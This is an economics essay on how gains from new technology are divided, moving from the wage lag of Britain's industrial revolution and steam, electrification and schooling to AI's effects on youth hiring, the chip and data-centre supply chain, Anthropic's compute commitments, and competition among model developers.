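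American industries became more concentrated while software spread. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that the average share of an industry's sales going to its four largest firms rose between 1982 and 2012, from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail and from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing. The labour share, the part of income paid out in wages, fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. This was mainly because sales moved to firms whose labour share was already low, and less because the typical firm cut its own.

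Other economists think these figures give a misleading picture of competition. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration fell in many local markets while it rose nationally. When a national chain opens in a town with two shops, it increases its share of national sales but gives shoppers there a third choice. Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise found that concentration in American manufacturing was roughly stable once they counted sales by foreign firms. The local figures depend on how researchers draw market boundaries, so they do not settle the question either.

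Concentration can also rise because the best firms attract more customers. Autor and colleagues lean towards this view because the industries that became more concentrated also tended to innovate more. In that case, both customers and the owners of large firms could have gained.

How much of the saving a chain keeps depends on how many rivals have equally good software. As in the cotton-mill example, a chain with no equal can price its goods just below those of its small rivals and keep nearly all of the saving, while two equally good chains would pass most of it on to customers. But each chain has to pay for its own software, as two railways on the same route each had to pay for their own track, so a market may have room for only a few chains.

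## Wages and skills

Firms can pass most of their savings on to customers and still pay their workers little more than before. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent, according to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

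### Too few machines

Allen estimates that profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, while the labour share fell from about 60 per cent to about 50. The yearly return on capital roughly doubled, from near 10 per cent to more than 20.

He attributes this to a shortage of capital, which firms could not easily replace with labour. Suppose a country has 100 workers who each tend one machine, and a better design lets each of them tend two. The country now needs 200 machines to employ everyone. While it has only 120, 60 workers can run them all, so workers compete for jobs and owners can keep wages down. Once it has 200, owners have to compete for workers, and wages rise.

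Owners paid for the extra machines out of their profits. Household budgets from the time suggest that workers on average saved nothing, and Allen estimates that capitalists invested 19.6 per cent of their profits and landowners 13.8 per cent of their rents. At those rates, investment was about 7.5 per cent of national income in 1780, when profits were 23.3 per cent and rents 21.4 per cent, and 9.7 per cent in 1850, when profits were 42.1 per cent and rents 10.5 per cent. By 1850 there was enough capital to make use of the new methods, and wages began to rise with output. Low wages had in effect financed the investment that later raised wages, but most of the people who went without did not live to see the gains.

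Allen fitted his model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the movements in between. When he ran it again without population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip and house so many workers. But population growth alone was not enough to cause a lag, since the population grew as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output.

### Did the workers' share fall?

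Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures that Allen set out to explain. Allen's own sources imply that output per worker rose by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. With newer estimates of national output, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27 per cent, so wages still lagged, but by much less than in Allen's figures.

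The larger disagreement is about which prices to compare wages with. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought shows what they could afford, but estimating their share of national income requires the prices of what the country produced. Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, and the price of cloth was falling quickly, so a spinner's wage could buy only a little more food even though the employer had to sell much more cloth to pay it.

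Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1840 wages had risen by 34 per cent relative to the prices of British output, and output per worker had risen by 26 per cent, so the share was 55.8 × 1.34 / 1.26, or about 59 per cent. Relative to the cost of living, wages had risen by 16 per cent, which would put the share at about 51 per cent, close to Allen's 49. Most of the difference between their 1840 estimates therefore comes from the choice of price index.

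The table gives both sets of estimates, as percentages of national income. The rest went to landowners.

| Year | Labour (Allen) | Labour (Crafts) | Profits (Allen) | Profits (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 |

Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share, but in his figures the increase came from landowners' rents, which fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent of national income. The labour share dropped between 1770 and 1800, but steam engines did too little of Britain's work then to have caused this.

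Allen has a partial answer, because he also calculated the shares from money incomes, which avoids the choice of price index. He found that the labour share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that calculation relies on national income estimates made in the 1960s, and Crafts's output data are better, so the claim that industrialists as a class grew rich at workers' expense now looks weak. The claim that living standards rose slowly is stronger, although two other wage series that Crafts cites but rejects show real wages rising by 35 and 47 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

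### More people on the same land

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, accept that wages stagnated but give a different cause. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. When more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less, and wages fall unless something else pushes them up. For a given interest rate, their model of wages comes down to

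w = (a − αn) / (1 − β) + a constant

Here w, a and n are the logarithms of the wage, productivity and population. The number α measures how much output depends on land, and β how much it depends on capital.

Before the industrial revolution, α was about 0.54 and β about 0.23. England's population was growing by about 10 per cent a decade, which at those values would lower wages by about 7 per cent. Productivity growth of 2 per cent a decade would raise them by less than 3 per cent. By 1860 α had fallen to 0.29, β had risen to 0.35, and productivity was growing by 5 per cent a decade. The same population growth would then lower wages by about 4 per cent, and productivity growth would raise them by nearly 8 per cent.

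Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in α to coal and steam. Energy had previously come mostly from firewood, animals and people, all of which needed land for fuel, feed or food. In their account, steam eventually helped workers by making land less of a limit, although there were too few steam engines to explain much of the change before 1830.

This dispute is partly about data too. Bouscasse and colleagues use the wages of unskilled builders, which were flat in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800, when Allen's wages were flat, so they and Allen are to some extent explaining pauses at different dates. Their explanations also overlap, since Allen's model produces no pause without population growth. Their main disagreement about causes is over what the additional workers were short of. Allen argues that it was machines and housing, while Bouscasse and colleagues argue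 that it was land.

### Weavers and telephone operators

National averages hide large differences between workers. A technology complements a group of workers if it makes their labour worth more, and it replaces them if it does the same work for less. The same technology can first complement workers and then replace them within a single working life.

Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and Britain needed more weavers to turn it into cloth by hand. Crafts reports 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, before allowing for inflation. Then power looms began to replace the handloom weavers. By 1830 the weavers' pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left.

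American telephone operators lost their work more suddenly. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted more than half of the American telephone network to mechanical exchanges, which let callers dial numbers themselves. Because cities switched at different times, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could separate the effect of the new exchanges from that of other changes, such as the Depression, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

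When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have jobs as those before them, because clerical and service work grew. But Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators through later censuses and found that a decade on they were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

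The new exchanges therefore mainly harmed women who had already learned the job. A study of young women's employment alone would have missed this harm.

### Steam and skilled work

Steam engines seem to have raised pay in the industries that adopted them, though they made factory owners richer still. *The effect of mechanisation on labour* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2023) compares the French industrial censuses of the 1840s and 1860s, which cover 2,614 local industries (such as flour milling in one district) that existed at both dates.

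As Reichardt did for American states, the researchers used access to coal to isolate the effect of steam. They also used each district's distance to Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town from which knowledge of steam engines spread through France. They estimate that employment grew 122 per cent more, revenue 147 per cent more and men's wages 20 per cent more in industries that adopted steam than in those that did not. Neither workers' share of revenue nor the proportion of women and children in the workforce changed noticeably.

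Adopting steam could raise a firm's average wage even if none of its existing workers got a pay increase. In 1835 the owner of a foundry near Besançon wanted more water power, but the river authorities refused because it would have made the river too shallow for boats. He bought two steam engines instead and had to hire eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic. The foreman and the mechanic would have earned more than an ordinary worker.

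The French censuses did not record skills, so they can't show how much of the 20 per cent came from hiring better-paid people. They also can't show whether adopters took work from firms elsewhere. As in Reichardt's study, some of the effect could come from coal burned in furnaces. *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026) therefore used a different comparison, based on how well steam suited each industry and how much a district could save by replacing water power. It again found that steam went with more jobs and higher wages.

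Steam may also have affected skills for more than a century. Becker, Dustmann and Ku (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle Between Skills and Technology*, matched the number of steam engines per worker in Prussian counties in 1875 with German social security records from 1975 to 2019. In places with one standard deviation more steam engines per worker, modern wages were 2.6 to 3.5 per cent higher and the share of highly skilled workers was 11 per cent larger. More productive firms accounted for nearly half of the difference in wages, and education for another 20 per cent.

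Becker and colleagues suggest that engines created work for mechanics and engineers, that technical schools grew up to train them, and that firms then developed technology that used their skills. Regions with many engines did produce more valuable patents between 1877 and 1918 and had a wider range of occupations in 1939. The results hold when Becker and colleagues use distance to coal-bearing rock to predict the number of engines. Still, much else happened in Germany between 1875 and 1975 that could have affected the results, and the sample leaves out Bavaria, which was mostly agricultural before the Second World War and later became Germany's richest state.

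### Schools and the pay gap

Electric motors raised the demand for educated factory workers. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, 1998) compares American manufacturing industries between 1909 and 1929. Those that had more capital per worker and bought more of their power as electricity paid their production workers substantially more. The 1940 census, the first to record schooling, showed that the same industries employed better-educated workers on the factory floor. Motors could do much of the hauling and carrying that unskilled workers had done, but factories needed skilled workers to maintain the machines.

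The pay gap between educated workers and everyone else narrowed because schools expanded faster than demand for educated workers. About 9 per cent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. Using Iowa's 1915 census, Goldin and Katz estimated that each additional year of high school raised a man's earnings by about 11 per cent. The figure was lower by 1940.

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), they turned this into a simple calculation. The pay gap between graduates and others grows at a rate of

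(growth in demand for graduates − growth in supply of graduates) / 1.64

with both measured relative to other workers. The 1.64 reflects how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. Between 1960 and 1980 the relative supply of American college graduates grew by about 3.8 per cent a year and demand by about 3.7, so the pay gap hardly changed. Between 1980 and 2005 demand grew by 3.5 per cent a year but supply by only 2.0. The gap therefore grew by about 0.9 per cent a year, or roughly a quarter over the whole period. Supply had slowed down much more than demand had.

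However, Goldin and Katz could not observe demand for skill, so they inferred it from the pay gap using the same formula. Anything else that moved the gap, such as weaker unions, therefore counts as a change in demand.

The spread of broadband in Norway gives cleaner evidence of how one technology affects the pay gap. In the 2000s a public programme with a limited budget brought broadband to some municipalities earlier than others. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used these differences in timing to compare workers and firms. When 10 per cent more of a municipality gained access, the wages of skilled workers rose by roughly 0.2 per cent, while less skilled workers did slightly worse. Broadband seems to have helped people whose work involved analysis and judgement, while taking over some routine tasks.

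### Can a good supply of skills spread the gains?

The American high schools are the best evidence that it can. They gave more people the skills that employers wanted in electrified factories and offices, which kept a small educated group from collecting all the extra pay. In the terms of the cotton-mill example, educated workers were a scarce input, and the schools increased the supply.

Schooling would have done less for workers in industrial Britain. Allen notes that literacy and schooling barely rose and that relative pay between occupations stayed the same, which suggests that employers had no growing need for educated workers. More schools could hardly have saved the handloom weavers' trade, though they could have helped the weavers' children find other work.

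A larger supply of skilled workers can also encourage firms to develop technology that uses their skills, as Becker and colleagues think happened in Germany. Demand for skill then rises too, so the pay gap may not close. Regions with good schools and many engines pulled ahead of other regions for a century, and the gains spread within those regions but did not reach the others.

Unions also narrowed the American pay gap at about the same time. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu used opinion surveys going back to 1936 and found that union households earned roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than similar households without a union member. At mid-century, union members were less educated on average than other workers, so the extra pay went mostly to people who would otherwise have earned less. Unions therefore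 probably caused some of the narrowing that we might credit to schools.

Unions sometimes supported new machines. As locomotives grew larger in the late nineteenth century, they burned more coal, and railways could have needed more than one fireman to shovel it. Automatic stokers let one fireman feed a large engine. *Labor Augmenting or Job-Replacing?*, a study that draws on union publications and railway correspondence, reports that the firemen's union pressed railways to install the stokers. The feared job losses did not happen, and firemen with stokers had better working conditions than those who still shovelled by hand.

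### Whose hiring and pay AI has changed

The clearest change so far is that American employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. If the number of young people in less-exposed jobs had risen by 10 per cent, the number in exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11 per cent.

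The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Employers have mostly cut hiring rather than dismissed people, and base pay has hardly changed. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

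AI may not be the only cause of the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they compare workers with similar education. Some of it began before generative AI spread, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

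Employers in France seem to be doing something similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the French central bank in October 2026, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts are also ending, so total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from employment elsewhere.

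Recent American graduates, however, are not noticeably more likely to be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined government survey data for June to August 2026. Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed made no difference.

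Both American findings could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate isn't unemployed. Most young women who might once have become telephone operators also found other work. Unemployment figures don't show whether people earn less or learn fewer skills in these other jobs.

The evidence on pay is weaker. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to do. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. The fall was 24.3 per cent for service workers and close to zero for the best paid. The payroll records show almost the reverse.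 Low-paid service workers had received unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could look like an effect of AI. The payroll study follows far more workers and is probably the better guide.

### When the technology supplies the skill

Electric motors and broadband made some skills more valuable but still relied on people to supply them, whereas AI may supply the skill itself. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies to customers, based on what had worked well in past conversations. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced improved the most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their work became slightly worse.

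In Goldin and Katz's formula, an assistant like this adds to the supply of skill. It could narrow the pay gap, as the high schools did. But high-school graduates could take their skills to another employer, whereas a firm rents the assistant's skill from an AI company. Inexperienced agents may gain little from it if anyone else could do the job equally well with the same help.

Earlier machines also replaced skills, as when the power loom did the work of trained weavers. But each machine replaced a narrow set of skills, and workers or their children could learn something it could not do. Many of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators took clerical jobs. AI can already do some clerical work, and some of the programming and analysis that people might study next. If that continues, training more people will do less to spread the gains than it did in the 1920s, and who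 gains will depend more on how many companies can supply AI and what they charge for it.

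## Compute: chips, data centres and the money to build them

How many companies can supply AI depends partly on how many can get compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Compute is the largest expense for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue.

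### The supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips starts with ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips, though Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and packaging plants, mostly TSMC's, join memory and processors into one component.

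Nvidia designs most accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in AI, and pays TSMC to make them. AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators too. Cloud companies install accelerators in data centres and rent them out. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller ones include Oracle and CoreWeave. AI developers rent the accelerators and sell access to their models.

| Stage | Serious suppliers | Company | Gross margin | Operating margin |
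|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 1 | ASML | 57.5% | – |
| Chip fabrication | 1 to 3 | TSMC | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Fast memory | 3 | SK Hynix | – | 58% |
| Accelerators | about 4 | Nvidia | 74.8% | 67% |
| Cloud | 3 large, several smaller | Amazon | – | 35% |
| AI models | about 5 | Anthropic | – | −4% |

Operating margins, unlike gross margins, deduct research and overheads. The figures for ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are from the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's is from the end of 2025, and memory prices have risen since, so its margin is probably higher now. Amazon's is for its cloud division in 2025. Anthropic's covers the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company made a 10 per cent profit in the first half of the year by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay.

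Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter. TSMC made about $27 billion, and ASML's profit after tax was about €5 billion.

ASML does not have the highest margin even though it has no rival for its best machines, possibly because it sells them to only a few chipmakers. TSMC can't replace ASML as a supplier, and ASML could not easily replace TSMC's orders, so their assets are what Teece calls cospecialised. Nvidia has many more customers and can more easily do without any one of them. Margins also depend on how much of the work a company does itself, and Nvidia outsources its manufacturing.

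A rough calculation shows how much suppliers might keep when a customer pays Anthropic 100. Anthropic spends 58 of it on compute. If a cloud company keeps 35 per cent of the 58, it makes 20 and spends the other 38 on equipment, buildings, electricity and staff. If two thirds of the 38 pays for Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia receives 25, keeps 17 as profit and spends 8 on overheads and suppliers. Nvidia's real share is smaller because Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, but the split resembles that of the notebook computer, where Intel and Microsoft earned more than HP.

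### Where the shortage is

Several stages are short of capacity at once. ASML had planned to make 30 per cent more machines in 2027 and possibly another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The two increases would raise output by 69 per cent, but Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that the planned capacity would still fall short of demand in both years. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

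TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that nobody could tell whether it would widen. Packaging is also a constraint. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's earnings call, quotes Wei as believing that no other company can yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's.

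Memory is scarce enough to affect people who never use AI. The companies that make fast memory for accelerators also make the memory in phones and computers, so phone buyers are in effect competing with data centres for the same factories.

Nvidia deals with the shortage by ordering far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These orders secure Nvidia's own supply and leave less for rival chip designers, much as Insull's exclusive contracts with equipment makers stopped a competitor from building power stations in Chicago. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 per cent next quarter, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, mentions rising costs. Memory makers and TSMC may be taking more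 of the rent, although early production of a new chip, Vera Rubin, could also explain the expected fall.

### Does compute favour established firms?

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's argument to generative AI. They expected patents to protect AI models poorly, and secrecy and know-how to protect them only for a while. They therefore expected profits to go to whoever controlled six complementary assets: compute, systems for running models for customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and user feedback that improves a model.

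They expected large technology companies to control most of these assets and newcomers to build applications on top of the large companies' models, as app makers do on Apple's and Google's phones. As an example of compute costs, they noted that Meta was buying 350,000 Nvidia chips for about $10 billion. Anthropic now spends that much on compute every three months.

They were right about the cost but only partly right about who could pay it. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and now sells some of the strongest models in the world. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. Smaller companies can get accelerators too. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies were $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, almost three times those of a year earlier.

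Anthropic rents most of its compute from established companies, some of which own shares in it. These companies did not confine Anthropic to making applications, but they collect a large part of its revenue. Nvidia has gained more than any of them, and it sells to the large technology companies that Azoulay and colleagues describe. Azoulay and colleagues did allow that the decisive assets might not yet be visible, and that new companies might end up controlling them.

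Azoulay and colleagues also thought cheaper training methods could make compute less of an advantage. They pointed to research showing that developers can use a smaller model and train it on more data, and to a method for adapting large models without fully retraining them.

Even a large training run can be a small part of a developer's spending. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations on accelerators that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would need about 69 million accelerator-hours. Rented at $2.50 an hour, the accelerators would cost about $170 million, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter.

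The rest of the spending goes to running models for customers and to research, including the many experiments that come before a final training run. A newcomer with good ideas could probably pay for one training run, but would struggle to match the experiments behind it or to serve millions of customers.

Better algorithms can make compute more valuable. Suppose an accelerator handles 100 requests an hour, each worth 1 to the customer, and a new algorithm lets it handle 200. If customers have enough extra requests worth nearly as much, the accelerator earns close to 200 an hour. But if the price of a request falls below 0.50, it earns less than before. The current shortage suggests that demand has so far grown fast enough to keep accelerators valuable.

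### Paying for data centres

Developers and cloud companies have to order compute years before they know how much they will sell. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta forecast that they would together invest roughly $500 billion that year, much of it in data centres. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter.

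Cloud companies are more willing to build if a customer promises to pay. Reuters reported that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of this was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Anthropic's public filing in October listed $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70 per cent of them non-cancellable.

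Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases of all kinds totalled $900.9 billion in a November filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional or came with a right to terminate.

About $71 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was about $68 billion, so it needs to keep growing to pay its suppliers out of sales. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the year's commitments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it considers possible.

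Ordering too little is also costly. Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times its compute costs between the second and third quarters, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Not all its contracts are rigid. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). This limits what Anthropic would owe if demand fell, but also lets SpaceX leave if another customer offers more.

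### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Amazon rents compute to Anthropic and also invests in it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes $8 billion of notes that Amazon bought between 2023 and 2025 and is converting into shares, plus a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon committed another $25 billion in April 2026.

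Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a developer, which spends all of it on that company's cloud. If providing the compute costs 6.5, the cloud company gets its 10 back, reports a profit of 3.5 and still owns the shares. In effect, it has paid 6.5 for them. An investor without a cloud business would pay the full 10. Suppliers that invest in their customers can therefore afford to back developers that other investors would find too expensive.

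These investments make demand for compute look stronger than it is, because some of the money comes from the seller. They can also tie a developer to its investor. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that some agreements required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

### How long a chip keeps its value

A cloud company's reported profits depend on how quickly it writes off its accelerators. Suppose it buys some for 60 and earns 15 a year from them after running costs. If it expects them to last six years, it subtracts 10 a year for depreciation and reports a profit of 5. If nobody wants to rent them after three years, it has collected only 45 and lost 15. Its accounts would show a profit for three years and then a loss of 30 when it wrote off the remaining value.

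In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the largest buyers were writing off their accelerators too slowly. He thought the chips would be useful for only two or three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because they use them that long. Two of the buyers revised their estimates in opposite directions in 2025. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so fast, and Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

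The evidence currently favours Nvidia. When developers pay extra for short-term compute, even old accelerators can be rented out. That could change when the new factories open. Old accelerators use more electricity for the same work, so they would be the first to become worthless if rents fell. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the shortage will last.

### Who loses if demand falls short

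Developers' shareholders would lose first, because most of the contracts can't be cancelled. If a developer could not pay, its cloud suppliers would have to find other customers in a weak market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other profits to absorb the loss, but smaller cloud companies that have borrowed heavily do not. CoreWeave's shares and bonds both fell sharply in the week of TSMC's October results (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*).

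Lenders are taking on some of the risk too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan in which investors would lend about $36 billion to a new company that buys Google's accelerators and leases them to Anthropic. About $4.5 billion of the debt would be the riskiest kind. If Anthropic stopped paying and the accelerators sold for $20 billion, lenders would be about $16 billion short. The holders of the riskiest debt would lose all their $4.5 billion, and the other lenders would face a loss of about $11 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google make the accelerators, has reportedly agreed to support their resale value, so it would cover part of that $11 billion.

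In a glut, Nvidia would still have to honour its $390 billion of orders, about ten months of its current revenue. It has also made commitments to customers worth roughly $150 billion. TSMC and ASML would be left with factories they did not need. AI users would probably gain, since owners of idle accelerators would rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity.

### Patent, railway or power station?

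Data centres resemble railways in that they cost a lot to build and relatively little to run, and rivals can build more of them. Once built, they may have to compete on price, as British railways did, which is partly why the railways' owners earned so little. But a customer can send its work to a data centre hundreds of miles away, so data centre owners lack the local monopoly that a railway had in a small town with a single line. Railway track also lasts for decades, while accelerators and other equipment, which make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, lose their value within years. Excess capacity should therefore disappear sooner, although investors would also lose their money faster.

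Like power stations, data centres have to stay busy to cover their fixed costs. An AI developer can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, much as Insull combined daytime demand from factories with evening demand for lighting. But unlike regulated electric utilities, cloud companies have no exclusive territories, and no commission limits their prices.

The chips themselves are more like Watt's engine, because Nvidia sells the best version and other companies sell imperfect substitutes. Programmers have also written a lot of AI software for Nvidia's chips, as they once wrote PC software for Windows. A large developer can afford to rewrite its software for Google's or Amazon's chips, which limits what Nvidia can charge it, but smaller customers have less choice.

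However, rival chips do not relieve the shortage further up the supply chain. Wei says almost every AI company works with TSMC, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google usually still needs TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and the same three companies' memory. Competition between chip designers would lower Nvidia's profits, but while factories are full, some of that money would go to the factories' owners instead of users. TSMC's control rests on experience, so it has no fixed end date as Watt's did. When Tesla and SpaceX started their own chip project, TSMC discussed working with them but insisted on running any shared factory itself.

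Export controls have shut Nvidia out of part of its market, and its latest forecast includes no sales of data-centre accelerators to China. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell most of those chips elsewhere, so the controls mainly hurt Chinese developers in the short term. They also give Huawei and other Chinese chip designers a large home market where Nvidia offers little competition, though these companies must do without ASML's best machines. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell one of its older accelerators to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that controls access to a scarce input can try to collect rent from it, as a patent holder would.

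Antitrust action would probably do little about the shortage. Forcing Nvidia to share its designs would not create more factories. Bell's free patents likewise did not help rival telephone makers while Bell controlled the customers. Azoulay and colleagues suggest dividing up the scarce assets or giving smaller companies shared access to them. Authorities could more easily ban agreements that make a developer spend its investor's money on the investor's cloud. Developers could then look for cheaper compute. Authorities could also examine mergers such as Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models.

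## Model weights

Any large AI developer can rent much the same accelerators as its rivals, so it profits only if customers pay more for its models than the compute costs. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Weights do not wear out, and their owner can copy them to another data centre for almost nothing.

### Room for one developer or several

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts: a large fixed cost to train it (about $130 million in compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023), a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a small cost to produce each answer. One company can therefore serve the whole market more cheaply than two, as a single railway can.

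The fixed sum has also been growing. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for leading models had been roughly tripling each year. Suppose developers together collect 12 billion a year beyond the cost of answering requests, and each has to spend 3 billion a year to keep up. The market then has room for four developers. If the required spending triples in a year while the amount they collect doubles, each developer has to spend 9 billion and the total is 24 billion, so there is room for two. After another year at the same rates, there is room for one.

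Other forces push the same way. Customers' conversations give a popular developer more data to train on, and people tend to keep using the assistant they know. The developer with the best model can also use it to write code for the next one, which could widen its lead. Network effects matter less than they did for Bell or Microsoft, because ChatGPT becomes only slightly better for existing users when someone new signs up.

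Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found fierce competition in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been clearly ahead a year earlier, but 16 developers had since made models better than the original version. Users who compared answers would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 per cent of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. Economists call competition that pushes prices down this far Bertrand competition. As with rival railways on the same route, it leaves nothing to pay for the fixed cost, which here is training.

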